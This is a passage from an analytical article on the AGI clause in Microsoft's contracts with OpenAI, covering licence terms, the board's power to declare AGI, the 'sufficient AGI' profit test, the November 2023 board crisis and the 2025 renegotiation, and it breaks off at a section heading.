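# The AGI clause and intellectual property rights in Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

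## The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership and the place of AGI in it

Since 2019 Microsoft has financed OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sold it computing power and held a licence to its technology. For most of that time the licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies' contracts define as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. These terms became known as the AGI clause. The companies rewrote them in October 2025 and again in April 2026. On the day of the second change, Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead.

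The clause has drawn attention well beyond contract law because it seemed to allow OpenAI to put safety ahead of Microsoft's commercial interests. A lab that believes it has built a dangerous system may want to withhold it or train the next one more slowly, but an investor with rights to the lab's technology and a share of its revenue may have the means to object. Microsoft's ability to do so depends on individual contract terms, several of which the public knows only second-hand.

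### The two companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015. Microsoft was not among the first backers. According to court filings that GeekWire reviewed, OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, and moved to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in 2016. The relationship then nearly lapsed. In 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives turned down a request for 10,000 servers because of the cost, and in early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a seller of interchangeable chips. By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind after looking into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. The filings come from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft,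 and they are a partial record because Musk's side selected them.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a new company beneath the nonprofit to raise money from investors, whose returns would be capped. Microsoft put in $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email that July that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining". She expected the main financial return to come from Azure.

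Microsoft could veto some major decisions at OpenAI, although it had no seat on the board. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, that needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. It invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, puts the whole commitment at $13.0 billion, of which Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026.

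Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company's veto rights covered OpenAI's decision to give up its capped-profit structure. GeekWire reports that OpenAI needed to complete the change by the end of 2025 because a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on it. The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft and OpenAI settled new AGI terms in the same agreement. The Foundation owns only a minority of the shares, but *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reports that the plan OpenAI adopted in May 2025 called for the nonprofit's board to retain control.

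Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new corporation after the restructuring, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion. New investors had diluted it to about 25% by the time of the 2026 annual report. Hood's forecast about Azure held up. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments as well as cloud bills. That is nearly twice the total Microsoft had promised to invest. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the figure for the following quarter alone was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft therefore has at least three separate interests in OpenAI, as a shareholder, a supplier and a licensee, and a contract term that affects one may not affect the others.

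### Licences, weights and APIs

A licence is permission to use something that someone else still owns. An exclusive licence prevents the owner from granting the same right to anyone else, while a non-exclusive licence does not. Either kind can cover any amount of the owner's intellectual property, from very little to all of it.

What a licensee can do with an AI model depends heavily on whether it gets the model weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training and that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without further help from the developer, and can usually train it further for their own purposes. Most customers don't get the weights. They use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and get back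 answers. A developer that wants to withhold a model can shut off an API within hours, but to get back weights that another company has already copied, it would have to rely on a contract and, ultimately, a court.

The word "exclusive" in these contracts also applies to things other than intellectual property. Under the 2019 deal Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which restricted where OpenAI could buy computing power. In January 2025 that became a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first, and in October 2025 that right ended. Microsoft (2025) also described the API as "exclusive to Azure", so a business that wanted OpenAI's models through an API could not get them from Amazon's or Google's cloud. OpenAI could therefore free itself from Microsoft as a supplier without changing Microsoft's licence to the models, and this is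 more or less what happened during 2025.

Until April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a percentage of its own revenue, called a revenue share. The companies' summaries give no percentage, but *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) cites market watchers who put OpenAI's payment at a fifth of its revenue.

### Why OpenAI licensed only "pre-AGI" technology

The first announcement of the partnership already implied an exception for AGI, though only through the adjective "pre-AGI". OpenAI (2019) published the announcement on 22 July 2019 in a post by Greg Brockman, one of its founders. Brockman explained that training ever larger models takes a great deal of computing power, and that the obvious way to pay for it would be to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the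 preferred partner for bringing them to market.

Brockman's post does not explain why OpenAI would not sell the rights to AGI itself, but the reason can be inferred from OpenAI's other commitments. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the 2019 post adds that the economic gains should be widely shared. A nonprofit with that mission could sell early models to one company to fund research, but selling that company the rights to AGI would have handed over the technology the nonprofit existed to look after. The profit cap served a similar purpose by limiting investors' returns if the technology became enormously valuable. If Hood was right that the cap was too high to limit returns in practice, the AGI exception mattered more for protecting the mission.

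The same post describes a joint computing platform on Azure "which will scale to AGI", so Microsoft was, oddly, paying to help build a system that its licence would not cover. The filings suggest two reasons why it might have accepted this. Hood's reasoning about Azure did not depend on owning AGI, because OpenAI would be buying computing power while AGI was being developed. AGI may also have looked remote. Harry Shum, who led AI research at Microsoft, told colleagues in 2018 that a visit to OpenAI the year before had revealed no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Neither remark was given as a reason for the exception, and Microsoft's negotiators may have had other reasons.

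Brockman's post also defines AGI, as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert and can master more fields than any one human. The contract instead follows the Charter's definition almost word for word: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The post's definition concerns knowledge and skill rather than economically valuable work, so a system could plausibly meet one definition well before the other. As Willison observes, an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's.

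### The versions of the contract

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April 2026 amendment to the companies' agreement as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. The table lists the main versions of the agreement, along with the February 2026 joint statement in which OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed the existing terms.

| Date | AGI trigger | Microsoft's licence | What is public |
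|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | AGI lies outside the licence; OpenAI's board decides when the company has reached it | Commercial licence to pre-AGI technology | The contract, as a trial exhibit since 2026 |
| September 2020 | No separate trigger reported | Exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model | Press accounts |
| January 2023 | Reported profit test: a system able to generate about $100 billion | Licence continues; wording unpublished | Press reports and testimony |
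| January 2025 | Not mentioned | Models and infrastructure, for use in Microsoft's products, through 2030 | Microsoft's summary |
| 28 October 2025 | An expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI | Joint summary |
| 27 February 2026 | Definition and process unchanged | Exclusive licence unchanged | Joint statement |
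| 27 April 2026 | None mentioned; payments no longer depend on technical progress | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 | Joint summary |

Some of these entries are better documented than others. The 36-page contract from 2019 is the only version whose full text has become public. It was released as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. The case went before a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Hayden Field reported the contract's release in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), one of the running updates that Lopatto and Field (2026) wrote from the courtroom. GeekWire's coverage of the 2020 GPT-3 licence contains little beyond Musk's complaint at the time that exclusive licensing seemed "like the opposite of open".

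The 2023 terms are the hardest to establish. The $100 billion test comes from a December 2024 report in The Information, based on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Willison quotes it from TechCrunch's summary. The figure was the total profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, which ties this version of AGI to the capped-profit structure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court in May 2026 that the company's $13 billion had gone into a series of intellectual property licensing agreements, according to California Insider. By that description, each investment paid partly for the licence.

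The account from 2025 onwards relies on the companies' own announcements. These are good evidence for the terms they include, since both companies either put their names to them or would have objected, but leaving a term out is much weaker evidence that it was not in the contract. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft listed the "key elements" of the partnership without mentioning AGI, although the clause was in force and the companies would spend part of that year renegotiating it. The April 2026 summary by OpenAI (2026) does not contain the term either. Willison's conclusion that the clause is dead is based on a phrase about payments, which continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

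Regulatory filings could supply the missing text, but so far they have added financial figures and hardly any terms. Microsoft's 2026 annual report lists contracts ranging from employee stock plans to Nadella's 2014 offer letter as exhibits, but no agreement with OpenAI. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document that precedes a sale of shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It said that it had not decided when to go ahead. A public S-1 would be worth reading closely because US rules generally require a company to attach its material contracts, though often with passages redacted.

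*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on 28 July 2026, appears to describe the April amendment, although it says the companies had revised their partnership "again". It gives the same terms as the amendment of 27 April: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, a cap on OpenAI's payments, and an end to Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. In the annual report it signed on 29 July, Microsoft names only two recent extensions of the partnership, those of October 2025 and April 2026.

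## How OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI

The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes only the definition of AGI from the companies' 2019 contract. OpenAI's website, a British regulator and press reports, including trial coverage, describe how the board was to apply the definition and what would then happen to Microsoft's licence.

The Competition and Markets Authority spent fifteen months investigating whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), draws on the agreements themselves, although the published version omits many terms at the companies' request. The companies signed two agreements in July 2019, one on development and commercialisation and the other on Microsoft's investment. They replaced both in March 2021 and again in January 2023, so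 the 2019 contract released at the trial was no longer in force when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI was still using that contract's definition of AGI, in the same words, on its website in late 2023.

### Who could declare AGI, and how Microsoft could object

CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes OpenAI's web page about its structure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." This was the board of the nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit arm. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) gives the number of directors as six. At the start of November 2023, three of them held senior jobs at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three were independent (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). If a declaration required a simple majority, neither group could have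 made one alone.

The Competition and Markets Authority found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but that Microsoft never used the right and the 2023 agreements left it out. Appointing a director would have given Microsoft a vote on whether to declare AGI. After the 2023 agreements, it could influence that decision only from outside the board.

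Accounts differ on how much influence Microsoft had over the declaration. OpenAI's description includes no role for Microsoft. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler wrote in October 2025 that the board had the right to make the declaration "in consultation with Microsoft". Consultation would have given Microsoft advance notice and a chance to argue, but no veto.

Microsoft could also have sued. US courts generally expect a company with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, and OpenAI's board would have had trouble defending a declaration that an ordinary chatbot was AGI. In a closer case, the outcome would have depended largely on what the judge thought the contract required. The court might have examined whether the system met the definition, with economists and engineers testifying for each side, or only whether the directors had decided honestly and on reasonable grounds.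 OpenAI would have found the second much easier to prove. Its published wording slightly favours that narrower review, because it gives the determination to the board.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Musk's first lawsuit asked the court to determine whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, might qualify as AGI, and that the answer could affect the partnership with Microsoft. Musk was not a party to Microsoft's contract, so even a ruling in his favour might not have bound the board.

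### What Microsoft would have lost and kept

OpenAI said an AGI system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", and that those terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology". On this wording, Microsoft would have lost any right to the model that the board declared to be AGI and to later models that also met the definition, but would have kept its licence to everything earlier.

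Microsoft held copies of some of that earlier technology. In October 2020 Altman texted Musk, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A declaration would therefore not have forced Microsoft to switch off products that ran on older models.

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* gives a harsher account, in which Microsoft's existing licences and other commercial terms "will end when the board says AGI has appeared". OpenAI's own wording and the Competition and Markets Authority's both count against this. The regulator described an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property with certain exceptions, including property "in relation to AGI", over which OpenAI kept exclusive rights. An exception leaves the rest of a licence in force, though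 "in relation to" may cover more than the AGI model itself, such as the training methods behind it.

The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported in its coverage of the trial that, under the early agreements, Microsoft had no interest in OpenAI's technology after the company reached AGI. This describes a cut-off by date, which differs from an exclusion covering only AGI systems. Either rule would exclude the first AGI model. But suppose that a month after the declaration OpenAI trained a small, cheap translation model that was nowhere near AGI. Microsoft would be entitled to it if the exclusion covered only AGI systems, but not if the licence ended on the day of the declaration. The difference could be worth a lot of money, because a company with AGI would probably use it to improve its other technology.

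In 2019 OpenAI seemed to have a way to withhold technology from Microsoft besides declaring AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", which would have let it keep even a pre-AGI model from Microsoft. By 2023 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property in general, and OpenAI had a duty to disclose certain things to it. If OpenAI had lost the option Brockman described by then, the AGI exclusion had become far more important to it than in 2019.

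Reports from the trial conflict on when Microsoft gained rights to AGI. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to AGI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Piedmont Exedra dates the change to the 2025 restructuring. The later date has much better support, because the British regulator found in March 2025 that the licence still excluded AGI. Molo may have been referring to a profit test that the companies reportedly added in 2023. That test could have let Microsoft keep using a system that met the 2019 definition of AGI but not the new profit threshold.

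### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion figure

The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI provision in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. The agreement the companies signed in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, reportedly contained a second test, called "sufficient AGI".

To meet the test, OpenAI had to show that a system could generate about $100 billion in profits, but it did not have to earn the money first. Microsoft had to agree that the system qualified, but could not unreasonably refuse. This description comes entirely from press reports.

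The $100 billion matched the earliest investors' capped returns, so a system able to make that much could in principle pay them in full. Microsoft would therefore lose access to new technology only when OpenAI had a system capable of earning Microsoft's promised return. But such a system might never earn the money. If the board declared sufficient AGI and then kept the system off the market for safety reasons, investors would have had to wait for other products to repay them.

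Some accounts treated the test as a definition of AGI itself. In *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*, Maxwell (2024) wrote that the companies had secretly agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had developed a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The headline of Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* makes a similar claim. But the 2019 definition contains no profit figure, and OpenAI was still publishing that definition ten months after it signed the 2023 agreement. The test's name also suggests that a system must meet a financial threshold in addition to being AGI.

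Profit is a poor measure of general ability. A system that only placed advertisements might make $100 billion without outperforming people at most kinds of work, and a system that did outperform them might make very little if competitors released equally good ones and prices collapsed. It is unclear from the reports how the contract treated a system that passed one test and failed the other, which was perhaps the most important detail in the agreement for Microsoft.

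To show that a system "could" generate $100 billion in profit, OpenAI would have needed a bold forecast. Its revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, according to the Competition and Markets Authority, so the threshold was more than 28 times a year's sales, before any costs. If OpenAI had predicted profits of $20 billion a year for five years, Microsoft could have replied that rivals would catch up within eighteen months, and a judge might well have found that a reasonable ground for refusing. Although Microsoft could not refuse unreasonably, it therefore had a real say, which it lacked under the older test.

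### The $92 billion memo

Evidence at the trial included a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from Brad Smith, the company's president. The memo projected that Microsoft alone would receive a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. GeekWire reports that a footnote described a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. Inflation adjustments would have been added to that, according to Luciano-Adams, and the annual increases would have continued until Microsoft reached its target.

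Leaving inflation aside, and assuming that OpenAI had paid nothing towards the target in the meantime, the sums work out as follows.

| 20% increases applied | Target return |
|---|---|
| None | $92.0 billion |
| One | $110.4 billion |
| Two | $132.5 billion |
| Three | $159.0 billion |
| Four | $190.8 billion |

Molo said in court that the target would have more than doubled in less than four years. Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero. Molo's claim is correct only if the 20% annual increases compound, in which case the original $92 billion target passes $184 billion after about 3.8 years. Adding a flat 20% of the original target each year would give $165.6 billion after four years. The target never doubled, because the companies replaced capped returns with ordinary shares in October 2025, during the first year of increases.

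Neither GeekWire nor Luciano-Adams connects the memo with the AGI test, and the reports on sufficient AGI give a fixed figure of about $100 billion. A connection is plausible, since both numbers reflect what OpenAI had promised its investors. If the contract defined the threshold as whatever OpenAI owed those investors at the time, the threshold would have risen by roughly a fifth each year from 2025, and sufficient AGI would have become harder to reach the longer OpenAI waited, whereas a fixed threshold would have become easier to reach as OpenAI's business grew. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, put the amount needed to repay every investor under the 2023 agreement at $275 billion. That is nearly three times the reported threshold, so the threshold evidently did not cover every investor.

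### Applying the definition to hard cases

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The exact boundary of AGI mattered little when the definition served to explain OpenAI's mission, but in the contract it had to determine which systems Microsoft could use.

A system that outperforms people at most office work but can do nothing physical might or might not qualify as AGI, depending on how one measures work. If office jobs account for 60% of all wages but only 40% of all hours, a system that outperforms people at nine-tenths of office work outperforms them at 54% of all work by wages and 36% by hours. It would therefore qualify only if work is measured by wages. The words "economically valuable" suggest measuring by wages, which would have helped OpenAI, but the choice of country could reverse the result, because farming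 and manual trades employ a larger share of people in poorer economies. "Humans" is also imprecise, because a system may do better work than the average accountant but worse work than a good one.

The 2019 definition would probably have covered a capable system that OpenAI had finished but never deployed. Nothing in the wording requires anyone to use the system, and OpenAI could have tested it against professionals on realistic tasks. Microsoft might have objected that tests tend to overstate a system's ability, because real work involves missing information and impatient customers. That objection is fair when the evidence is weak, but it is a poor argument for requiring deployment, because OpenAI would then have had to release the system, possibly to Microsoft, to establish that Microsoft had no right to it.

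The "sufficient AGI" test is harder to apply to the same system. If OpenAI thought a model too dangerous to sell, Microsoft could argue that the model could not generate any profit. OpenAI could reply that the test concerned what the model was capable of earning, whatever the company chose to do with it. The reported wording favours OpenAI, but a $100 billion forecast would have been less convincing the more safety restrictions a model needed.

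The other half of the definition, "highly autonomous", depends on how much human direction a system needs. A system might write better legal briefs than most lawyers, but only when a lawyer divides the job into steps and checks each one. That system would outperform people but wouldn't be highly autonomous. Human employees also take direction, however, so Microsoft would struggle to argue that a system lacked autonomy if it could take an assignment on Monday and return finished work on Friday with about as much supervision as a competent employee needs. Most systems on the way to AGI would fall somewhere between these two, and the word "highly" doesn't specify where to draw the line.

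GPT-4 came closest to causing a real dispute. Musk's complaint, reprinted in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter*, quotes Microsoft's own scientists, who wrote that the model "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2023, the scientists' enthusiasm could easily have become evidence in a contract dispute worth billions, and Microsoft would have had to explain their words. It had a decent explanation, since an incomplete AGI is not yet AGI and GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time.

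### The board's power in November 2023

The board never declared AGI, but in November 2023 it made a decision of comparable weight and reversed it within days. On 17 November it dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. The vote was 4–0, Piedmont Exedra reports, and the directors relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. The board had the legal authority to act without asking Microsoft, its largest investor, which opposed the decision.

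By the next day Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers for a new company. On 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a research lab, and on the 20th a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. According to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026), Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft but denied demanding that the board take Altman back. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us". Sutskever changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. On the evening of 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return.

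Microsoft seems to have played a large but not decisive part in Altman's return. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that his dismissal had nothing to do with the Microsoft partnership, but that he might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. It also found that OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition themselves, and it called Microsoft an influential actor rather than a driver of events.

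Microsoft also had some influence over who would sit on the next board, which would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Nadella objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the venture capitalist Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, GeekWire reports. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. He said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". Directors chosen for their business experience might judge well what a system could earn but be less willing to oppose Microsoft over a danger that had not yet appeared.

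Microsoft would have lost more from an AGI declaration than from a change of chief executive, so it would have had stronger reasons to resist. It also had the means to resist, because in 2023 it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and any AGI that the board withheld from Microsoft would have been running on its own servers. The British regulator found that Microsoft's control of computing power let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, although the looser terms of January 2025 reduced OpenAI's dependence.

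Nadella played down what Microsoft stood to lose. The American Bazaar reports that he told a magazine after Altman's removal, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", and added, "We are below them, above them, around them". In court he said he had wanted to reassure customers that products such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would keep working. His claim fits what outsiders know of the licence for GPT-4 and earlier models, but it cannot have been true of AGI, which the licence excluded. Yet the exclusion would have been worth much less to OpenAI if its staff had left. Microsoft would then have had the latest licensed models and the people best able to build their successors, and only a separate restriction on developing AGI itself would have held it back.

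The events of November 2023 are an imperfect guide to how a declaration of AGI would have gone, because the directors were acting against their chief executive and most of the company. If Altman and the staff had wanted to declare AGI, few of them would have taken jobs at Microsoft in protest, and the board would have been in a far stronger position. The clause was weakest in the situation where it mattered most for safety, when a few cautious directors wanted to hold back a system that everyone else at OpenAI wanted to sell.

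### The case for the clause and the case against it

The main argument for the clause was that it left control of AGI with people who owed nothing to investors. In a 2018 term sheet, OpenAI told prospective investors that its directors' fiduciary duties, or legal obligations to act in another's interests, "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". The directors could therefore refuse to give Microsoft a system worth hundreds of billions of dollars without breaching those duties. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends nonprofit control of OpenAI, describes a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. The AGI clause applied that priority to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor.

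Altman had suggested something similar in November 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Such a rule would have done little if Microsoft automatically received the technology and could release it itself. The exclusion prevented this, at least for systems that counted as AGI.

The clause did not limit Microsoft's rights to systems that fell short of AGI. A model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks could be very dangerous but still worse than people at most economically valuable work, and Microsoft's licence would have covered it. Declaring AGI also would not have stopped OpenAI from selling the system to the public, even on the same day it cut off Microsoft.

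The most common complaint about the definition is that it is vague, and the hard cases show that it is. The vagueness was excusable in 2019, when nobody knew what form AGI would take and any precise benchmark might soon have looked silly. Letting OpenAI's board decide avoided that problem, but it required both companies to trust the board, and OpenAI stood to gain from the decision.

Siegler calls this "a huge conflict of interest", and the financial incentives support his view. A declaration would have freed OpenAI's most valuable product from its commercial terms with Microsoft. Half of the directors in early November 2023 worked for OpenAI, and the nonprofit was due to collect whatever remained after investors reached their caps. The definition of AGI was so loose that even directors acting in good faith could have persuaded themselves it had arrived because they wanted OpenAI to be independent.

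The same conflict could also have delayed a declaration. While OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and servers, its directors had good reason to decide that each new model was not quite AGI. Musk's complaint alleges something similar, that OpenAI had already reached the threshold with GPT-4 and had locked the technology away for profit. There is little evidence that GPT-4 met the definition, but the incentive Musk described was real. The accounts of the clause mention a right to declare AGI but no duty to, so directors who believed OpenAI had reached it could have kept quiet and continued licensing the technology to Microsoft.

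## The 2025 dispute and the expert panel that was to verify AGI

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to replace its capped-profit structure, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI to give up the AGI clause. Most public information about the talks comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Information and WIRED. The outcome is better documented, because the companies published a joint summary of their new agreement on 28 October 2025, though not the agreement itself.

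### What each side could threaten

Microsoft could do OpenAI considerable harm by refusing to sign. On 18 June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was ready to abandon the talks if the two companies could not agree on issues such as the size of its future stake. It would then rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft prepared to abandon high stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). *Microsoft may halt OpenAI deal over restructuring disagreements* (2025) adds that Microsoft would keep that contract unless it received an offer at least as good.

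OpenAI had less time, because the SoftBank financing depended on a deal by the end of the year. By September it had also committed to buying $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations*.

The AGI clause was the weakness in Microsoft's position. According to The Information, the only risk to Microsoft's access through 2030 was that OpenAI's board would decide OpenAI had reached AGI. Suppose that in mid-2025 Microsoft expected new OpenAI models to be worth the same amount each year for the five and a half years left on the contract, and saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would successfully declare AGI at the end of 2027. Microsoft would lose three years of new models if that happened, so the clause would reduce the contract's expected value by about 16%. The loss would be greater if later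 models were worth more than earlier ones. Microsoft therefore had reason to pay for the clause's removal even if it thought a declaration unlikely.

OpenAI reportedly discussed invoking the AGI clause on the basis of an AI coding agent, a program that writes and tests software with little supervision. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) attributes this report to the Wall Street Journal. Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* credits the story to The Information and says the agent would have had to outperform an advanced human programmer. It is unclear whether the Journal and The Information learned of the discussions separately or one of the articles credits the wrong source.

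A coding agent would have been a poor candidate for AGI under the 2019 definition, because programming is a small part of all economically valuable work. Software developers are about 1% of American workers, and even at twice the average wage they would earn only about 2% of all pay. OpenAI could have argued that a program able to write any software could automate much other office work, but it would then have had to show the agent doing that work. The reported "sufficient AGI" test might have suited a coding agent better because it concerned profits, but Microsoft had a say in whether a system passed it.

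Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI in bad faith. Futurism notes that Microsoft could sue, but the case might last a long time. Citing the Journal's sources, Futurism also reports that some Microsoft executives had never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", and that the company accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. This is hard to reconcile with The Information's account that executives had few reservations at the time. Different executives may have held different views, and people recalling a contract six years later, during a dispute over it, have an interest in saying they disliked it from the start.

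A long lawsuit would have troubled OpenAI too, because the company would have been asking new investors for billions of dollars while fighting its largest shareholder over who owned its best technology. Declaring AGI would not have removed Microsoft's veto over the restructuring, and a court was unlikely to rule on the declaration before the end of the year. The threat was therefore a weak way to win Microsoft's consent in 2025, but a much stronger warning about what Microsoft could expect between 2026 and 2030 if it kept the old contract.

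Both companies had other ways to apply pressure. The Journal reported that OpenAI had discussed publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The companies also disagreed about Microsoft's rights to the technology of Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was thinking of buying for about $3 billion. Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI. Windows Central reports that Microsoft was testing other companies' models in Copilot and building its own, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, expected to be three to six months behind OpenAI's. If he was right, losing access to OpenAI's next model would have hurt Microsoft's business but not ruined it.

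### The "Five Levels" paper

The same dispute may have kept OpenAI from publishing a research paper. "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which set out a framework for classifying the stages of AI progress, seemed to be in its final stages in late 2024. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had hired a copy editor and was preparing illustrations for a blog post to announce the paper. According to eDiscovery Today, several of them said that people inside the company had cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold it back.

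A published scale of progress toward AGI would have given Microsoft something to quote if it disputed a declaration by OpenAI's board. Suppose OpenAI had published a scale whose fifth level was a system able to do most human work, and had rated its best model at level three. If the board declared AGI six months later because of a coding agent, Microsoft's lawyers could ask which level the agent had reached and who had tested it. They could also quote any statement by OpenAI that level-three systems still needed people to plan their work. Without a published scale, the directors only had to defend their reading of one loosely worded sentence.

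Publishing a scale beforehand could also have helped OpenAI by making a declaration of AGI look more honest. A judge might well have given weight to a declaration that followed a method OpenAI had already used on earlier models. The paper would have hurt OpenAI mainly if the company wanted to declare AGI early, or wanted Microsoft to think it might.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum denied the reported motive, telling WIRED it was "not accurate to suggest we held off" to protect the partnership. Another source said the paper had not met technical standards. The copy editor and the illustrations suggest that the problem came up late, but companies also drop papers late for ordinary scientific reasons. Both explanations could be true, since a claim about future capabilities that the evidence only partly supports is both bad science and risky in a contract dispute.

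Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's five-level scale for measuring progress in July 2024. A level-four system could help with inventions, and a more advanced one could do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune's writer could not tell where artificial superintelligence, a system more intelligent than all humans together, belonged on the scale. Google DeepMind had published a quite different scale in 2023. Because two leading labs measured progress so differently, either party to a lawsuit could have found a respectable scale to support its case.

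By March 2025 OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and described the first AGI as a step in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* contrasts this gradual picture with a contract that made rights and payments depend on a single declaration. The criticism is fair, although contracts often set a threshold for something that changes gradually, just as the law sets adulthood at eighteen. Age, however, is much easier to verify than AGI.

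### From the September memorandum to the October agreement

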